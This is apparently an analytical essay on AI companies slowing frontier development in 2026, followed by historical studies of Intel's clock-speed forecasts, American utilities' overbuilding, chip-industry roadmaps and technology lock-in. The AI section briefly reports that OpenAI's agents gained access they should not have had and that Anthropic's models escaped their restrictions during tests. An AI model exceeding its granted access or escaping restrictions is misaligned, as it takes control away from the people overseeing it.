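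Eleven days later Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In October Zvi had read the company's prospectus to mean that it would not slow down alone, so the delay was more than investors had reason to expect. Amodei said no incident had caused it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied in January. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

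Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, though UA.News described only the training delay. A halt to releases would affect income within weeks, much sooner than a training delay would. Amodei spoke of "costly delays" but gave no figure.

His new essay also set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that one is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic's own voluntary waiting period is 14 days. The race models would predict this gap, because a company risks less by waiting longer if the law makes its rivals wait too.

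OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours in an essay. They said the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and they proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. They also said the September pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and that the company often makes such decisions without knowing whether others follow similar standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

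OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, conceded that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The essay also didn't name anyone to verify the limits or any penalty for breaking them. *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, an article in The Information, reported that Altman had already presented three pacing proposals to employees in October and said that agreement between the companies would probably be difficult.

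### Conscience or fear of a lawsuit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that the company had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agreed that this was sometimes true, but said that Anthropic had failed to do it at other times and that circumstances had sometimes forced its decisions in ways outsiders could not easily see.

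OpenAI's pauses in August and September both began after its agents had gained access they should not have had, and while regulators were taking an interest in the companies. Moran reported that a coalition of advocacy groups is also suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A company that kept running the same experiments after an accident would look careless in court, so its lawyers and safety staff would probably both have advised a pause.

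Fear of liability and concern for safety would lead a company to act differently when nobody outside knows of a danger, or when fixing the known fault does not remove the danger. OpenAI resumed training once it had closed the gaps it had found. A company worried about liability would do that, but so might a conscientious company that thought the gaps were the whole problem.

Anthropic's delay in November fits the liability explanation less well because it followed no accident, but it was still commercially useful. A company asking for a law that would slow its competitors is more persuasive if it has already slowed itself. Anthropic had also just raised enough money to absorb a six-week delay easily. Amodei also argues that responsible behaviour attracts staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies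 then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, some caution earns back its cost, which is good for safety but makes it harder to learn what the company would sacrifice for it.

Mythos Preview is stronger evidence that an AI company acted on conscience. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic could have sold it to everyone, and no accident had forced the decision. But the company was short of compute at the time, and a limited release uses less.

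OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic's planned delay is about six weeks. Amodei said an extra year or two could make a real difference. The evidence suggests that these companies will accept weeks of delay, whatever their motives, but none has yet accepted losing its competitive position.

### Who keeps the score

Much of this record comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic grades its own safety goals in public. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reported meeting one on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to search for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. It compared the system's findings with those of outsiders it had paid to look for the same kind of flaw. The outsiders' findings are a real standard of comparison, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result. Williams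 and Freund likewise found that the February policy made the company more open but left it to report largely on itself.

Independent ratings do not yet reflect these changes. In December 2025, before any of the 2026 decisions, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C for safety overall. It gave no company more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The unsigned page *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0* says that the French organisation SaferAI lowered its rating of Anthropic's policy from 2.2 to 1.9 because of the February version. SaferAI appears to have published the same two numbers after an earlier revision, in October 2024, so the page may have mistaken an old downgrade for a new one.

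Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence because they would see decisions as the company made them. Anthropic has begun working with some. Their value will depend on whether they are allowed to publish a disagreement with the company before it releases the model.

### What the incidents cost

Companies would have a strong commercial reason to prevent accidents if accidents drove customers away, but sales figures so far show little sign of this. Anthropic had disclosed by early August that its models had escaped their restrictions during tests, yet its revenue in the third quarter was higher than in the whole first half of the year. Its revenue for the first nine months was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. The company might have grown faster without the incidents, but they did not visibly interrupt its growth.

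OpenAI's investors were more hesitant. In November the company was raising money at a valuation 47 per cent higher than in March, despite the incidents of July and September, but lower than it had hoped. The shortfall might reflect worries about safety, but investors were also growing warier of AI companies in general, and OpenAI had just postponed its listing.

Anthropic's market value reportedly fell from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, before Amodei announced the delay and while AI shares in general were falling. It is unclear how far the share price fell, because the $2 trillion includes shares that employees may still receive and the $1.3 trillion may not. If the lower figure leaves them out, the share price was roughly $98, about 12 per cent below its first trade and still above the $83 that investors had paid in the offering.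 If it includes them, the price had fallen to about $72.

The effect of the delay alone would be hard to detect in the share price. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, receiving every future profit six weeks late would cost a company worth $1.3 trillion about $10 billion, or 0.8 per cent of its value. By comparison, the shares had fallen 8.5 per cent on 20 November. A lasting loss of customers to OpenAI would cost far more than the delay, but would not appear in sales figures until some months after January.

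## Firms that planned on a trend past its physical limit

Anthropic's share price in November 2026 depended on what investors expected the company to earn many years later, but taking a long view does not make such expectations accurate. A company can plan decades ahead, invest heavily and still fail because it expects a trend to continue past the point where physics or economics stops it. Intel made this mistake with processor speeds in the early 2000s, and American electric utilities had made it with power stations a generation earlier.

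### Intel's forecast of ten gigahertz

A processor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, is made of tiny electrical switches called transistors. A clock signal keeps them in step, and a clock speed of 1 gigahertz (GHz) is a billion ticks a second. From the 1960s, manufacturers made transistors smaller and smaller. Smaller transistors switch faster, so clock speeds rose.

In August 2000 Intel announced NetBurst, the design behind its new Pentium 4 processor. NetBurst divided the work on each instruction into more and shorter steps, which together are called a pipeline. Shorter steps allow a faster clock. But a processor starts on later instructions before it knows whether the program will need them, and when it guesses wrong, it has to discard more work with a longer pipeline. When Intel launched the Pentium 4 that November, it advertised 20 steps, compared with 10 in the Pentium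 III, and speeds of 1.4 and 1.5 GHz.

Intel expected far more from the design. The Dutch magazine Computable reported from the August announcement that the company thought speeds above 11 GHz would be possible in 2006. In December Intel was planning 10 GHz processors within five to ten years, according to *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000). In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, the Intel executive Patrick Gelsinger (2001) forecast 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. In June 2001 Intel announced experimental transistors that it expected to bring processors close to 20 GHz in about 2007 (Intel, 2001).

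Outsiders found such figures plausible. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* noted that Intel's previous design had started at 150 MHz in 1995 and was heading for about 1.3 GHz, a nearly ninefold increase. The article predicted that NetBurst would reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years, which required a smaller gain of five to seven times.

Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz, and in 2010 the company's desktop processors still ran below 4 GHz. Gelsinger had also forecast a billion transistors on one chip by 2010, and Intel reached that number early. Transistors kept shrinking as he expected, but clock speeds stopped rising.

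### Why smaller transistors stopped bringing higher speed

A processor turns the electricity it uses into heat. Most of its power consumption in the 1990s followed a simple formula:

P = C × V² × f

P is power, C is capacitance (the electric charge the circuits must move per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency.

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out what happens when manufacturers shrink a transistor. If they make it 1.4 times smaller in each dimension, twice as many fit in the same area. Each transistor's capacitance falls to about 0.7 of what it was, and it can switch 1.4 times as fast. If engineers also lower the voltage to 0.7 of its old value, each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of its previous power. The same area therefore gives off the same heat, so the manufacturer gets twice the transistors and 1.4 times the speed without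 better cooling.

If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 times as much power as before, which is about the same. Each square centimetre now holds twice as many transistors, so it gives off twice as much heat. After three generations it gives off eight times as much.

Voltage had to stop falling because transistors leak some current even when they are off. Lowering the supply voltage makes a transistor slow unless the threshold voltage, at which it turns on, is lowered too. Shekhar Borkar, who ran Intel's circuit research laboratory, assumed in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999) that leakage rises tenfold for every 80 millivolts taken off the threshold at 30 °C, or every 100 millivolts at 100 °C. The rate depends on the heat energy of the electrons, which does not change with the size of the transistor. Borkar estimated that a chip's leakage power would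 grow about fivefold with each generation, or about 125-fold over three.

Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that from the mid-1990s manufacturers cut voltage roughly in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre. Chips with 0.5-micrometre features ran at 5 volts and those with 0.13-micrometre features at 1.3 volts, after which voltage hardly fell. If the pattern had lasted, the chips with 0.045-micrometre features that Intel began selling in 2007 would have run at 0.45 volts. They needed about 1 volt, and so, by Dennard's formula, roughly five times the power.

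Intel had used up its margin while voltage was still falling on schedule. Its designers had doubled the clock frequency with each generation instead of raising it 1.4 times, partly by using longer pipelines. This raised the heat per unit of area by about 1.4 times a generation. Horowitz and colleagues put the total increase at about thirtyfold. The industry's fastest processors had never achieved the constant power density that theory predicted.

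### Who warned Intel, and why it continued

Dennard's 1974 paper noted that threshold voltages could not keep falling. Intel engineers warned of the problem well before the Pentium 4 went on sale. Bob Colwell had led the design of the processors before NetBurst, and a review of his memoir, *The Pentium Chronicles*, credits him with foreseeing in 1998 that the race for clock speed would end. In 1999 Borkar calculated that, if trends continued, processors would use about 2,000 watts by 2010 if voltage kept falling and about 10,000 watts if it didn't. He noted that chips already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate, and said designers would have to limit chip size to stay near 100 watts.

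In the speech in which he forecast 20 to 30 GHz, Gelsinger warned that "business as usual" could not continue and that by 2010 chips would produce heat more densely than a nuclear reactor, according to IT World Canada's *Intel sees a roadblock ahead*. He also described the remedy Intel later chose, putting several processors on one chip, though he thought it suited servers better than personal computers. In a November 2001 press release, Intel named power and heat as limits on further progress.

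Intel's leaders therefore knew about the limit but believed, with some reason, that engineers would find a way past it. In 1989 Gelsinger and his colleagues had extrapolated twenty years of data and forecast processors running at over 250 megahertz in 2000. In 2000 the Pentium 4 ran six times as fast as that, so engineers who remembered the forecast had learned that they were more likely to err by being too cautious.

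The industry had also escaped a power crisis before. In the early 1980s, chips built with a technology called nMOS were using more than 10 watts, and manufacturers moved to CMOS, which used about a tenth as much power for a similar processor. Hot Chips' *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, slides from a 2005 conference, still cited that history and called power challenges "neither new nor fundamental". But by 2005 no replacement for CMOS was ready. Intel hoped to limit power use with better transistors and with "sleep transistors" that cut off current to idle parts of a chip. Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* reported that Intel still expected processors running at 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade.

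Customers gave Intel a commercial reason to keep raising clock speeds. Steve Pawlowski, an Intel engineer interviewed in The Register's *Happy 40th birthday, Intel 4004!* (2011), agreed that the emphasis on clock speed might have been a marketing decision, "but that's what people bought at the time". Processors then used perhaps 40 to 60 watts, so heat did not yet trouble buyers. Pawlowski also said that the success of the previous design had raised everyone's expectations, including his own. By his account, Intel recognized the problem when its server customers refused processors that used more than 130 watts.

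Pawlowski was explaining a failure years later, knowing how it had ended, so he may have remembered the causes as neater than they were. The commercial motive he describes is still plausible, because few computer buyers could judge how well a processor worked, but anyone could compare clock speeds. If Stein's reasoning about managers who favour what investors can see also applies to buyers, a company will improve the figure buyers look at and neglect the others.

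### The cancellation of Tejas

Early in 2004 Intel released Prescott, a Pentium 4 that had smaller transistors and an even longer pipeline, and that ran hot. Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported on 7 May that Intel had dropped Prescott's planned successor, Tejas, and a related server chip, Jayhawk, to concentrate on chips with two processors, or cores. Intel brought these dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*.

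An Intel spokesman first told IT World Canada that the company was switching to dual-core chips because they made more business sense, and that engineering difficulties had nothing to do with it. Soon afterwards Paul Otellini, Intel's president, confirmed that heat was the root of the change. In CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* he said that Intel would otherwise "have run into a power wall", because nobody can sell desktop processors that use 150 watts. The New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) quoted IBM's Bernard Meyerson as saying that "classical scaling is dead".

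Two slower cores avoid the problem because a slower processor can run at a lower voltage, and power depends strongly on voltage. If an engineer cuts both frequency and voltage by 20 per cent, power falls to 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, of its original level. Two such cores use about as much power as one fast core and can together do 1.6 times the work.

A chip with two cores delivers its full speed only if the software can divide its work between them. If half of a task has to run on one core, two cores at 80 per cent speed finish it only about 6 per cent sooner than one core at full speed. Until 2004, Intel's faster chips sped up the programs its customers already owned. After that, programmers had to rewrite their software to get the full benefit of a new chip.

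Late in 2004 Intel also cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4. Its chief executive, Craig Barrett, told eWeek (*Intels Barrett*) that Prescott was "the tail end of that architecture". Sam Naffziger (2006), a senior engineer at Intel's rival AMD, noted in his talk *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* that clock speeds had levelled off across the industry. But AMD had suffered less, because its Opteron server chip used less power and performed well at a lower clock speed.

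Intel recovered fairly quickly because a team in Israel had been developing a laptop processor from the pre-NetBurst design, and Intel built its next generation of processors from that work. It cancelled two products and lost some of the server market in changing course, but a company with its money tied up in buildings could not have changed course in two years.

### Seventy years of bigger power stations

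American electric utilities had more reason than Intel to trust their trend, because it had lasted longer. Most of their plants burned fuel to make steam, which drove a turbine connected to a generator. According to Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, the Chicago utility owner Samuel Insull installed a 5-megawatt turbine in 1905, 12-megawatt machines in 1911 and a 208-megawatt unit in 1929. Other utilities bought units of 1,000 megawatts in 1965 and 1,300 in 1972.

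Larger generating units produced electricity more cheaply. A steam pipe with three times the circumference needs roughly three times as much metal but carries nine times as much steam, and one large turbine needs fewer staff than several small ones. Plants also became more fuel-efficient. Thomas Edison's 1882 station turned 2.5 per cent of the energy in its fuel into electricity, and the best plants of the 1960s managed about 40 per cent.

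Adjusted for inflation, the price that households paid for electricity fell from $5.44 a kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970. Cheap electricity encouraged people to buy more appliances, rising demand justified larger plants, and larger plants lowered the price again. Consumption grew by an average of 7 per cent a year from 1920 to 1973, doubling about every ten years.

Efficiency stopped improving first, in the 1960s. An engine can turn at most 1 − T₁/T₂ of its heat into work, where T₂ is the temperature of the steam and T₁ that of the cooling water, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 540 °C and water at 30 °C, the limit is 63 per cent. Raising the steam to 650 °C lifts the limit only to 67 per cent, and real plants fall well short of it. Steam that hot also corrodes and weakens ordinary steel. The Eddystone plant near Philadelphia, which opened around 1960, was designed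 for such temperatures, but its operators had to run it cooler. Utilities found the most efficient plants unreliable and stopped ordering them.

Economies of scale ran out next. Units above 1,000 megawatts had distorted turbine blades and furnace problems, and managers went back to smaller ones. Robert Gordon's *Forward into the Past* (1992) used data on nearly all American fossil-fuel plants from 1948 to 1987 and found the same break, with labour productivity and fuel efficiency both rising rapidly until the late 1960s. Gordon called the industry a prime culprit in the slowdown of American productivity.

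Richard Hirsh, a historian of technology, argued in a 1989 book that most utility managers did not recognise how serious the technical problem was, or did not want to believe it. They concentrated instead on financial and public-relations problems, according to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's. The timing supports his argument, since efficiency had stalled several years before the 1973 oil crisis. Until then, better technology had offset the rising cost of materials and labour. When fuel prices and interest rates jumped in the 1970s, utilities could no longer offset the increases this way and had to ask regulators for higher prices.

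Customers responded by using less for a while after 1973, and consumption grew by only about 2.4 per cent a year over the following three decades. A utility that planned in 1973 for growth of 7 per cent a year would have built enough capacity by 1983 to meet almost twice the 1973 demand. At 2.4 per cent a year, demand would have risen by 27 per cent, leaving the utility with about 55 per cent more capacity than it needed.

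Forecasters gave up the old trend slowly. In 1974 the industry's reliability council expected demand to grow by more than 7 per cent a year over the next decade. It lowered its forecast almost every year, reaching about 3 per cent by 1983. By the early 1980s American utilities had capacity at least a third above peak demand, although a margin of 15 to 20 per cent was normally enough. They cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactors, mostly of the water-cooled type the industry had settled on in the 1960s.

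### The Washington default

In the early 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of publicly owned utilities in the state, set out to build five nuclear reactors with a combined capacity of about 6,000 megawatts. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold most of the region's cheap hydroelectric power, backed the first three. In 1976 Bonneville warned local utilities that it could not promise to cover the growth in their demand after 1983. Eighty-eight of them signed contracts for the last two reactors, agreeing to pay whether or not the plants produced electricity.

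The estimated cost of all five reactors rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion by 1981. Inflation, high interest rates, changing safety rules and poor management contributed. Demand was also growing much more slowly than the plan assumed, and higher electricity prices would slow it further. The agency cancelled the last two reactors in January 1982. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities had lacked the legal authority to sign their contracts, so they didn't have to pay. The agency then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. It finished only one of the five reactors.

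Seattle's city council had turned down a share in the last two reactors in 1976. It had commissioned a study of how people used electricity and how they would respond to higher prices, and it chose to encourage conservation instead. The council was planning for the same years as the 88 utilities and had much the same information, but it reached a better decision because it asked why demand had been growing.

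### How extrapolation differs from short-termism

The utilities' mistake was the opposite of short-termism. They spent billions on projects they believed customers would need, but the projects were worth less than they cost. They were among the most patient investors in the American economy, planning plants ten years before opening them and expecting to run them for decades. Regulators all but guaranteed their income, which made borrowing cheap.

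A longer planning horizon can make this mistake worse. Suppose a power station costs 100 and is forecast to earn 10 a year for 40 years. An impatient owner, who discounts future income at 12 per cent a year, values those earnings at 82 today and doesn't build. A patient owner, who discounts at 7 per cent, values them at 133 and builds. If demand then grows more slowly than forecast and the plant earns only 5 a year, its income is worth 67 to the patient owner, who has lost a third of the investment, while the impatient owner has avoided the loss by luck. Telecommunications companies that laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s also had investors who were willing to wait.

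Private utilities also had a profit motive to overbuild. Regulators set prices that let them earn a return on the money they had invested, so a bigger plant could mean a bigger profit, as the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962. This may explain some of the excess, but it can't explain the Washington agency's. The agency was publicly owned and had no shareholders, but it was just as exposed to a bad forecast.

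Building in smaller steps, rather than protecting managers from the stock market, would have helped both industries. On a system with 5,000 megawatts of demand, growth of 7 per cent adds 350 megawatts in the first year, and customers need all of a new 1,000-megawatt unit within three years. At 2.4 per cent, that takes about seven and a half years. At either rate, they need all of a 100-megawatt unit within a year. Hirsh and Sovacool describe how small plants became attractive in the 1980s because customers would soon need all their output and because they put less money at risk. A 1978 law had encouraged factories to build plants that produced both electricity and useful steam, many of them smaller than 100 megawatts.

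Intel's case is more mixed than the utilities'. Its engineers weren't short-sighted, since they were looking ten years ahead and spending heavily on research. But the company also pushed clock speed because higher speeds sold chips that year, and buyers who cared about the next year's electricity bill would have helped. Its mistake was partly a bad forecast and partly an unwillingness to give up a popular selling point.

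### Limits that the chip industry paid to pass

Intel's industry had an unusually systematic way of looking for limits. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, organised the first of a series of shared technology roadmaps, and manufacturers from other countries joined at the end of the decade. Engineers from competing companies, suppliers and universities listed what each future generation of chips would require, up to 15 years ahead. They coloured a requirement red if nobody knew a manufacturable way to meet it. In the early 2000s the roadmap called for packages, within three years, that could carry heat away from a chip two and a half to four times as well as existing ones, although the materials for them were unknown.

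The roadmaps helped because no chipmaker can move to a new generation of chips alone. Chipmakers buy machines and chemicals from dozens of suppliers, and a supplier will not spend years on a new machine unless it expects several customers to want it at the same time. A published date gave each company reason to believe the others would be ready. The roadmaps also showed researchers and governments where money was needed.

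Extreme-ultraviolet lithography is the industry's most expensive success of this kind. Chipmakers use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The smallest feature they can print in one exposure is roughly:

k × λ / NA

λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. The best machines of the 2000s used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an NA of 0.33, the limit falls to about 10 nanometres.

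Researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT printed patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light in the mid-1980s. In 1997 Intel led a group of chipmakers that paid American national laboratories about $250 million to develop the method, and the Dutch machine maker ASML joined two years later. Air and glass absorb extreme-ultraviolet light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent remains after ten reflections. ASML's machines make the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second, and for years they could not make enough of it to print wafers at a useful speed.

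The sponsors had hoped to use the method in factories by the middle of the 2000s, but it went into mass production more than a decade later, in 2019. By its own account, ASML spent more than €6 billion on the research over 17 years. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to ASML's research and to buy 23 per cent of its shares for €3.85 billion. These competitors were funding a machine that all of them would be able to buy. Investors in these listed companies tolerated the shared spending and the long wait.

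Paying early did not guarantee good choices. The industry spent years on lithography with a wavelength of 157 nanometres as an intermediate step, then abandoned it when engineers found that putting water between the lens and the wafer would extend the life of 193-nanometre machines. Intel led the 1997 group, but TSMC and Samsung put extreme-ultraviolet machines into mass production four years before it did.

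Intel financed the long search for a new kind of light during the same years in which it planned for 10 GHz, so the length of its planning horizon cannot explain why one effort succeeded and the other failed. The nature of the two limits explains more. Light with a shorter wavelength existed, and money and time could solve the remaining problems. Leakage depends on the heat energy of electrons, and no amount of money could change that dependence in the transistors the industry knew how to make. Intel could only get around the limit by giving up the goal of ever-higher clock speed.

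The roadmaps did not protect the industry from Intel's error either. The 2001 edition projected clock speeds of about 11.5 GHz in 2010 and nearly 29 GHz in 2016. Its contributors had marked heat as an unsolved problem but still extended the speed trend, as Gelsinger had done in his speech.

### What a choice of failures can prove

Intel and the Washington agency appear in histories of bad planning because their plans went wrong. Suppose 100 companies each plan on a trend continuing, and 10 of the trends break. A historian who studies the 10 failures will find extrapolation in every one. But extrapolation worked for the other 90 companies, so those 10 cases don't show that it usually fails.

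Extrapolation had served both industries well. A utility that dismissed forecasts of rising demand in 1930 would have left its customers short of power within a generation. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, held for decades after many people expected it to end. Intel's 1989 forecast for processors was too cautious. The two failures therefore don't show how often planners who trust a trend regret doing so.

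These cases are better evidence of how such failures happen than of how often they do. In both industries, the technical cause of the trend weakened before the trend did, and someone with the relevant expertise noticed. Managers kept planning on the trend because earlier warnings had proved wrong and because customers, suppliers and staff had arranged their work around growth. But similar warnings surely came before many trends that continued, and histories seldom record those false alarms. A warning from inside the company is worth investigating, but it does not prove that the limit is near.

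The extreme-ultraviolet case has the opposite bias, because people remember it for having succeeded. The companies behind 157-nanometre lithography also identified a limit early and spent money trying to get past it, but that technology failed, and people rarely cite it as an example of foresight.

A fairer test would use forecasts written before the outcome was known, and would count both hits and misses. The semiconductor roadmaps come close, since each edition contains dozens of dated predictions. They show that forecasters adjust late even when looking for limits is their job. In the editions from 2005 to 2013, the predicted dates for reaching a given size of transistor gate (the part that switches the current) slipped by three years and then by five.

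## How early commercial choices fix a technology's direction

Intel recovered from its clock-speed mistake within a few years because its engineers in Israel had already developed another design. But when a whole industry's buyers, suppliers and engineers have organised their work around one technology, nobody may have developed an alternative. Economists call it lock-in when a technology persists because people have built so much around it, even if a rival could have been better.

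### How sensible choices lead to the worse technology

The economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives the standard example. Buyers arrive one after another, and each adopts technology A or B. Each technology becomes more valuable to newcomers as more people use it, but B improves faster.

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
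|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 34 |

The first buyer can get 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B, and chooses A. After ten people choose A, the next buyer can get 11 from A but still only 4 from B. Everyone therefore chooses A, although if people had chosen B instead, its payoff would have matched A's after thirty adoptions and exceeded it later. If each payoff holds for ten buyers, a hundred buyers get a total of 1,450 from A, but would have got 1,750 from B. The totals are equal at seventy buyers, so A is the better choice for a smaller market.

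None of the buyers makes a mistake, because anyone who started with B would give up 6 to benefit later buyers, without compensation. That benefit is an externality, like the protection that safety spending gives strangers.

Correcting the choice gets more expensive over time. A government would have to pay the first buyer a little over 6 to pick B, but after fifty people had adopted A, it would have to pay the next buyer over 11, so a small subsidy introduced late would have no effect.

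*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed how accidents can decide which technology wins. Suppose half the buyers prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer's preference is worth 5, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's payoff. Once A is six adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so its lead can only grow. The same is true of B. With these invented numbers, one technology takes the market after 36 buyers on average. Each has an even chance, and an economist who knew everyone's preferences but not their order of arrival could not predict the winner.

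This happens only if a technology's payoff rises with adoption, which may be because producers learn from experience or because users gain from one another. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway if more of the lines it connects to use the same one. For some technologies, the payoff falls with adoption. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because engineers use the best dam sites first.

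Arthur also assumed that buyers couldn't wait for a technology to improve, because their old equipment had worn out, and that they considered only their own payoff, which depended on earlier adopters but not later ones. He assumed too that nobody owned either technology or could set its price, and critics have concentrated on this assumption.

### What an owner of the better technology could do

An owner of B could pay people to start using it. The first ten buyers would need 6 each and the next ten would need 3 each to match the 10 that A offers. The third group of ten would be indifferent, so a token payment would be enough, and the owner would have spent about 90. After that, B would be worth more than an A that nobody had adopted, and the owner could charge the remaining seventy buyers the difference, up to 840 in total.

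Whether this is a good investment depends partly on the owner's discount rate. If each group of ten took five years to arrive, the plan would return about 7.6 per cent a year. An owner would therefore go ahead at a discount rate of 7 per cent but not at 15 per cent.

A may have an owner too. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis imagine two owners bidding for early adopters. They argue that the better technology should win because it creates more value, so its owner can offer adopters more. A's owner could profitably offer up to 1,450. Liebowitz and Margolis put B's limit at 2,090, but the payoffs for a hundred buyers add up to 1,750, which is still more than A's owner could offer.

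A buyer's payoff can also rise as others join later, as it does with a telephone network. If all hundred buyers knew the payoffs in the table, they could all choose B and receive 34 each, but only if they expected one another to do so. If everyone expects the others to choose A, each gets 20 from A and would get only 4 by choosing B alone, so staying with A is just as stable. Arthur thought that expectations about later buyers could make lock-in worse.

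The history of home video recorders supports the critics. Sony began selling Betamax machines in 1975, two years before RCA brought the rival VHS format to American shops. VHS used a bigger cassette and could record for longer. By mid-1979 it was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States. Liebowitz and Margolis report that the magazine *Consumer Reports* judged VHS's picture better twice and Beta's once, and found no difference in a fourth test, which undercuts the common story that the worse format won. VHS overcame a two-year lead because it had wealthy sponsors and an advantage that buyers could see.

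### The submarine reactor that became the standard

A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms, and a coolant to carry the heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. This makes them compact, but ordinary water absorbs neutrons, so they need enriched uranium. Reactors moderated by graphite or by heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, can run on natural uranium.

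In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Pressurised light-water reactors did instead. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) traced this largely to the US Navy. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, and the United States already had enrichment plants for making bombs. The Navy tried a sodium-cooled reactor in a second submarine, the Seawolf, but soon replaced it with a light-water one.

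In the mid-1950s the American government wanted a civilian nuclear power station quickly, partly to show that the technology had peaceful uses. It gave the job to Rickover's organisation, which adapted a reactor designed for an aircraft carrier. The plant opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The government then helped sell the same technology abroad, offering European buyers loans and enriched fuel under a 1958 agreement.

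Reactor manufacturers then added a large subsidy of their own. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price and to pay for any overrun itself. Over the next three years, General Electric and its competitor Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants on similar terms, losing hundreds of millions of dollars on them, perhaps as much as $1 billion. But the contracts persuaded utilities that reactors were now an ordinary product, and in 1966 and 1967 they ordered about fifty more, mostly without a fixed price. They placed these orders before Oyster Creek entered commercial service at the end of 1969.

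The reactor makers did what Liebowitz and Margolis expect of a far-sighted owner of a technology. They paid early customers to adopt it and hoped to earn the money back later. But their spending extended a lead that light water already had thanks to the Navy. No sponsor of a gas-cooled or heavy-water design could afford to lose as much money in the American market. Competition between owners favours the better technology only if its owner knows it is better and has comparable funds.

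France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Britain persisted with gas and had long delays. Work on the Dungeness B station began in 1965, but it didn't supply electricity until 1983. Colorado's gas-cooled Fort St. Vrain plant closed in 1989 after a decade of breakdowns. Canada's heavy-water reactors ran reliably, and operators could refuel them without shutting them down, but heavy water is expensive and few other countries bought the reactors.

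It's hard to say from this record whether light water was the wrong choice. Cowan's article describes it as a technology that experts considered inferior, yet most of its rivals performed badly in use. They may have been worse designs, or they may have lacked the experience that hundreds of light-water plants provided. Their poor performance can't settle the question, because lock-in would also produce weak rivals. The Navy chose light water for its compactness, which a power station on land doesn't need, although a compact reactor is also cheaper to build.

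Liebowitz and Margolis count an outcome as a market failure only if a feasible arrangement could have avoided it. Regret based only on what people learned later doesn't qualify. By that test, the utilities' choices in 1966 were probably not a market failure, because nobody had enough operating experience to rank the designs.

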